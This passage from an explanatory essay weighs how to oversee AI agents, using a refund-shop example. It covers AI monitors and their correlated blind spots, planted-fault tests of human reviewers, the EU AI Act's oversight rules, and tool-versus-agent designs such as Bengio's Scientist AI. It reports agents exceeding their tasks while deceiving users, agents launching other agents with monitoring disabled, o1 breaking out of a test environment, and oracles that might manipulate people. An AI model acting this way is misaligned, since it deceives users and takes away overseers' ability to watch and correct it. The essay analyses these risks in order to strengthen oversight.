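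A sudden incident would put more strain on the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags, which would take people 100 weeks to review at 50 a week. They acknowledge that a company would presumably move staff to the problem, but the agents could continue working in the meantime.

### AI systems that watch agents

The best argument for AI monitors is that some checks wouldn't happen without them. After its testing incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that other agents had reached the internet. A first scan looked for clues such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a person more than 400 working years at five minutes each. A monitor can also check an action in the seconds before an agent carries it out, and it isn't subject to the lapses in attention that a person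 can have after half an hour.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list begun in March 2026, includes 25 incidents in which agents both knowingly exceeded their task and were deceptive about it. In five of these, the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked closely. But no agent on the list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident then on the list. Pistillo and colleagues cite a later report in which OpenAI disclosed that its agents had started other agents with monitoring turned off.

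Critics object that an AI monitor only moves the dependency, because the shop now relies on a second AI system instead of the manager to spot a bad refund, and somebody has to check that system too. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model or have similar training, they may miss the same things.

Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and the monitor misses one mistake in ten. If the monitor's errors are independent of the agent's, 0.1% of refunds go out wrong. Now suppose the monitor can't detect half of the agent's mistakes because both systems rely on the same forged courier pages, and it still misses one in ten of the rest. Then 55% of the mistakes get through (50% + 5%), and 0.55% of refunds go out wrong. The monitor stops only 45% of the mistakes, although a test with ordinary mistakes would have shown that it catches 90%.

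Monitors can still be useful, since a human reviewer may believe the forgery too, but the second check should be as different from the first as possible. A simple program that compares the parcel's recorded weight with the weight of a pair of boots might catch cases that both AI systems miss.

Relying on another system to watch for problems is common and often sensible. People rely on smoke alarms because they can't stay awake all night to check for smoke. But a monitor that has stopped working looks much like one that has found nothing wrong, which is why smoke alarms have a test button.

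The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of this kind. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both a safety filter on conversations between contractors and Anthropic's models and the filter's records, so nothing reached the people who might have noticed. The filter was there to stop people misusing the models in chats, but an agent's monitor can also fail without alerting anyone.

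Even a working search can find a problem too late. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic didn't find a January incident until August. In the shop, seven months would be far too late to recover a payment.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole chain of monitors and human reviewers. A company would plant known faults in its agents' work, such as a piece of code with a hidden weakness, and count how many get past both. Other industries already do this. US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens that staff are watching, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows. Apollo Research has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after them.

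The shop could plant five false claims a week among the real ones and set the payment tool to block any that the manager approves. If the manager had refused 40 of the 50 after ten weeks, the shop would know that the manager catches roughly 67% to 89% of claims like these. This estimate would probably be too high for real fraud, since people are more careful when they suspect a test, and real fraudsters may be more inventive than whoever writes the false claims. But the planted claims would give the manager something to find every day, which might make it easier to stay alert.

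### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

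Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it even if the shop were in the EU. The agent probably would count as high-risk if the shop also had it decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

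Article 14 aims for oversight that works. It uses the word "effectively" and doesn't treat a person's approval as sufficient. It generally doesn't require approval. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the article mostly requires developers to make good oversight possible, and sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. The part about automation bias looks particularly weak, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it.

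Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, make particular people responsible for it, and decide in advance which actions need approval, especially irreversible or high-stakes ones. It also warns about automation bias and recommends regular checks on whether human oversight is working. This addresses the weakness in Article 14 more directly, but the framework is voluntary, and organisations can decide what to check.

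Under either document, oversight could exist in name only unless somebody measures the results. Suppose the manager has completed a training course, has the authority to refuse any refund, and has a stop button on the desk. This appears to meet all the requirements of Article 14. But if the manager approves all 41 refunds in two minutes, at about three seconds each, an inspector who reads only the shop's policies will not notice. The approval times would be a clue, and the number of planted false claims the manager approved would be better evidence.

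## Whether keeping AI reactive would be safer

If agents are this hard to supervise, developers could instead build powerful systems that answer questions and leave every action to people. Making such a system reactive isn't enough, because a reactive system can still have the authority to act. Knight Capital's trading software, for example, could place orders without asking anyone. Most proposals therefore also remove that authority, the system's goals, or both.

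### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which hoped to make a superintelligent agent safe by giving it the right goals. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that releasing such an agent would end in disaster, even if a hundred experts had checked its design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He wanted researchers to consider building a "tool" instead.

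A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its user, because it isn't instructed to bring about a result. A tool version of the refund agent would list the 41 claims with a recommendation for each, and the manager would make the payments.

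Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program. When a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a search through an enormous number of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, biologists may be unable to tell whether it would work. The planner therefore has to choose what to tell people, and its designers have to define what counts as a good explanation.

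Suppose developers score a shop's AI tool by how short the queue is after the manager reads its advice. A false warning of an inspection tomorrow would score well, because the manager would clear the queue by lunchtime. If they score the tool by whether its predictions come true, a forecast that the shop will close could come true because it made the staff leave.

Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but thought that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. His objection concerns how the system calculates the best way to reach a goal, while Karnofsky's proposal mainly changes what happens after that calculation. A tool can do the calculation and still need a person to act on the result, just as a chess engine can choose a move but need a person to move the pieces on a wooden board.

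### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four kinds of system in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

| Kind | What it does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Reports which of the 41 claims are valid |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Clears today's queue and stops |
| Sovereign | Pursues a broad, long-term aim without waiting for commands | Runs customer service indefinitely |
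| Tool | Performs a function, though nobody designed it to pursue goals | Sorts claims by age and amount |

The refund agent is a genie of modest ability. An oracle may be less safe than it sounds, because it could have a goal of its own, such as answering correctly. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern summarises Bostrom's concerns that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owner a great deal of power, which the owner could misuse.

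The main advantages of oracles are that people can confine them fairly easily and can sometimes check their answers with little effort. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them in seconds. People can't check other answers, such as a proposed cure for cancer, with a quick calculation.

Tools start without goals, but a tool that can solve hard problems needs a way to search for solutions. Gwern points out that this search could itself come to plan in dangerous ways. Yudkowsky's objection is similar, and the problem applies whether or not the designers call their system a tool.

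### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI doesn't have to resemble a single mind with goals. Companies already offer AI as separate services, such as translation and image recognition. Drexler expects the range of services to grow until it covers nearly every task, including the development of new services. Some services would be agents, but with stable, limited tasks.

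Drexler uses translation to show that a system can have broad knowledge but narrow goals. A translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is to take in one text and return another. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, they penalise any computing time it uses for something else.

Drexler also has an answer to the problem of manipulative advice. Suppose an advisory system can recommend that the shop buy a warehouse scanner, worth 10 to the shop, or redesign its returns form, worth 6. If the system describes both plans honestly, the manager is 40% likely to accept the scanner and 90% likely to accept the redesign. If the developers optimise the system for results, it compares expected values of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and recommends the redesign, the worse plan. It could raise the expected value to 9 by exaggerating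 the scanner's benefits until the manager is 90% likely to buy it.

Drexler would score each plan by its result *if the manager accepts it*. The scanner then scores 10 and the form 6. Exaggeration doesn't raise either score, because the chance of acceptance is no longer part of it.

This is a neat solution, but developers have to choose it. Drexler warns that competition may favour whichever advice people find most appealing. A company that judges its advisory system by how often customers follow its recommendations is again including the chance of acceptance in the score.

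### Why tools might become agents

In an essay first published in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people won't stick with reactive AI tools even if they are safer than agents.

Agents are more useful to their owners than reactive systems, because people want a task done more than they want good instructions for doing it. A person who has to approve each step also limits how fast the work can go. If approval takes up a share c of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the work at most 1/c times as fast. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast computer could only double the system's speed. People may also make the results worse. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games in chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers.

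The other premise is that choosing actions improves learning and reasoning. Suppose a courier charges extra above a certain weight between 0 and 10 kg, and the shop's software has to find that weight to within 0.1 kg. It would need roughly 100 quotes for parcels of random weight, but only seven if it can choose each weight and so halve the range each time. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by studying human games but became superhuman by playing against itself. A system can also choose how long to work on a problem, which parts of the input to concentrate on, and when to consult a database.

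Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. This proviso matters a lot, because an agent that can decline to act may still act when it shouldn't, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

The spread of agents since 2025 strongly supports the premise about usefulness. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on AI risk, explains that companies are trying to build agents because doing so makes business sense and users want them. But this doesn't show that owners prefer agents for everything. For example, ExxonMobil's system for choosing drilling equipment could act under supervision, but the company only lets it advise.

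The premise about learning is less settled. Most of the actions on Gwern's list happen inside a computer. Choosing training examples or spending longer on a difficult claim doesn't require acting in the outside world, so a system that only answers questions could do these things too. If it needs new data from outside, it can recommend an experiment for people to run, as Karnofsky suggested. Language models also gained much of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, before developers turned them into agents. Considerable intelligence evidently doesn't require much freedom to act, though further progress might.

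*If Anyone Builds It* goes further and claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. This warning applies to systems trained to complete tasks, and much less to a system trained only to estimate how likely things are.

### The Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Given a question and a possible answer, it would estimate the probability that the answer is true. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it.

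An ordinary language model estimates what people are likely to write. A customer who writes "I've sent the boots back" may be right, mistaken or lying. The Scientist AI would instead treat the customer's sentence as an observation and consider what might have caused it. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a model that imitates people may imitate their goals.

It would have two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a weight:

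P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

Here D is the data and T is a theory. P(D | T) measures how well the theory predicts the data, and P(T) favours simple theories. In the usual version, P(T) halves with every extra bit of information needed to state the theory. The second part, an inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories according to their weights:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

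No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate this average. Much of its training could use artificial examples generated by the world model, just as AlphaGo learned from games generated by the rules of Go.

Suppose the courier's page shows that the boots have arrived. The page may be genuine, or the customer may have forged it. Both theories predict the page equally well, but the forgery theory takes three more bits to describe, so it gets an eighth of the other's weight, making the weights 8/9 and 1/9. If a refund has a 1% chance of being wrong when the page is genuine and a 90% chance when it is forged, the overall chance is 8/9 × 1% + 1/9 × 90%, or about 11%. A system that adopted only the most likely theory would estimate 1%.

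### Why it is meant to have no goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system is dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could affect the world only through its answers, and several features of its design are meant to keep it from having goals.

The most important point is that each question has a single correct answer, the probability that follows from the theories and the data. A common way to train a system towards that answer is to score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the true probability of fraud is 70%, reporting 70% scores an average of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. Reporting 90% to alarm the manager scores an average of −0.76, so the system gains nothing by distorting its answer to influence anyone.

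The inference machine would also handle each question separately, with no memory for storing a plan. Its training would not depend on what its answers cause. For forecasts that might make themselves true, people could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This deals with the forecast that the shop will close, because frightening the real staff can't make a prediction about the imagined world more accurate.

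These arguments apply fully only to a perfectly trained system. A real network would approximate the correct probabilities, and its errors might be harmful. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to reduce these errors and make the system safer, whereas they expect it to make agents more dangerous. But when they wrote, researchers had tried the necessary methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the results may depend on the language in which the system states its theories, since a theory that is short in one language may be long in another.

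### Using it to check agents

Bengio and colleagues expect others to build agents anyway, so they also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the action is blocked if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the shop would hold the refund for the boots, because the estimate is 11%. A guardrail that relied only on the most likely theory would have allowed the refund.

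The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may find actions whose dangers the guardrail can't detect. In the short term, the team would build one by training an existing language model further, which offers weaker assurances than the full design.

Small risks also add up over a run, just as errors do. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would allow 100 actions that each have an independent 0.9% chance of causing harm, even though the chance that at least one of them causes harm is about 60%. The guardrail would therefore need to assess the whole run as well as each step.

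### Adding a loop from outside

A system without goals can still become part of a system that has them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software carry out the answers, and feed the results back to it. Developers already turn language models into agents in much the same way.

The proposed defence is for another copy of the Scientist AI to screen questions and answers and withhold any answer that is too likely to cause harm. This could stop a careless user, but somebody with their own copy of the system could remove the screening. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that technical measures need support from laws and international agreements.

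The system itself could even suggest adding a loop. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources its owner controls. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. Even without any desire for power, the shop's tool might recommend connecting itself to the payment system because that is the easiest way to clear the queue.

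However, the manager can still say no. If a system can act only after somebody connects it to something, people have at least one more chance to prevent an accident. This protects much less against people who want an unsafe agent, which is why Karnofsky thought that dealing with them called for security measures rather than better-designed goals.

### Following advice without judging it

Leaving actions to people helps only if they think about the AI's recommendations before acting on them. Gwern expects users to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation bias suggests the same. If the manager accepts every recommendation unread, the tool controls the shop's actions much as an agent would, with only a slight delay.

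Advice can also have effects that nobody chose. A navigation app doesn't control any cars, but it changes traffic if thousands of drivers follow its directions down the same side street. Each driver may have judged the advice sensibly without any way to see the overall result.

Drexler's scoring method and the Scientist AI both reduce the risk of *deceptive* advice, which a busy manager would be unlikely to spot, but they don't prevent honest mistakes. The Scientist AI would at least report when it was unsure, and people could ask it to justify each step of an explanation. The shop could then have the manager look closely only at claims with a probability of fraud between, say, 5% and 95%. This would work if the probabilities were accurate, which the shop could test against past claims. For rare disasters there may be no past cases, and people would have to trust the system's probabilities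 without testing them.

### Competition from agents

Even if reactive systems were safer, companies that used them might lose business to companies that used agents. Bengio and colleagues share this worry, and say that competition between companies for profit and between countries for military advantage favours more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only real solution, but think it would be easier to achieve if countries could get most of the benefits of AI without agents.

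Drexler thinks the pressure to hand decisions to machines is weaker than it looks for the most important decisions. Missile defence and financial trading require speed, so people will probably hand those decisions over. In long-term strategy, quality matters more, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Senior people have good reason to keep the final choice for themselves, and they may lose little by doing so.

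How much faster the shop would be without the manager depends on what one measures. If the agent spends 30 seconds on a claim and the manager spends two minutes checking it, removing the manager makes processing five times as fast. But if the parcel takes two days to come back, the customer's total wait falls by less than 0.1%. A rival without a manager would win few customers on speed, though it would save on wages. Competition is therefore a strong objection to requiring a person's decision in high-frequency trading, but a fairly weak one in drug development, where a trial may take years.

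### Limiting autonomy by task

Few of these writers want to ban agents, and Mitchell and colleagues object only to full autonomy. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents might be safe enough if developers limit what the agents know, what they can do and how far ahead they can plan. A driving agent, for instance, needs to control a car but doesn't need to write software or send email. Karnofsky would let a tool collect data without review once people had seen that a particular kind of request worked as intended.

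The shop could let an agent pay refunds under £50 to the original card, where speed saves wages and mistakes are small. It could use a system that only answers questions to assess suspected fraud and suggest changes to the refund policy, where a mistake could affect thousands of customers and nobody needs a decision within seconds.

The division can break down if the shop connects the parts. Suppose the fraud system's answers go straight to the payment agent, whose results go back to the fraud system as new data. Each part still does its narrow job, but together they decide who gets paid without human involvement, and no one has assessed the combination. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding such agent-like behaviour need further study. Until they are known, the shop would have to review every new connection between its systems as carefully as it would a new agent.
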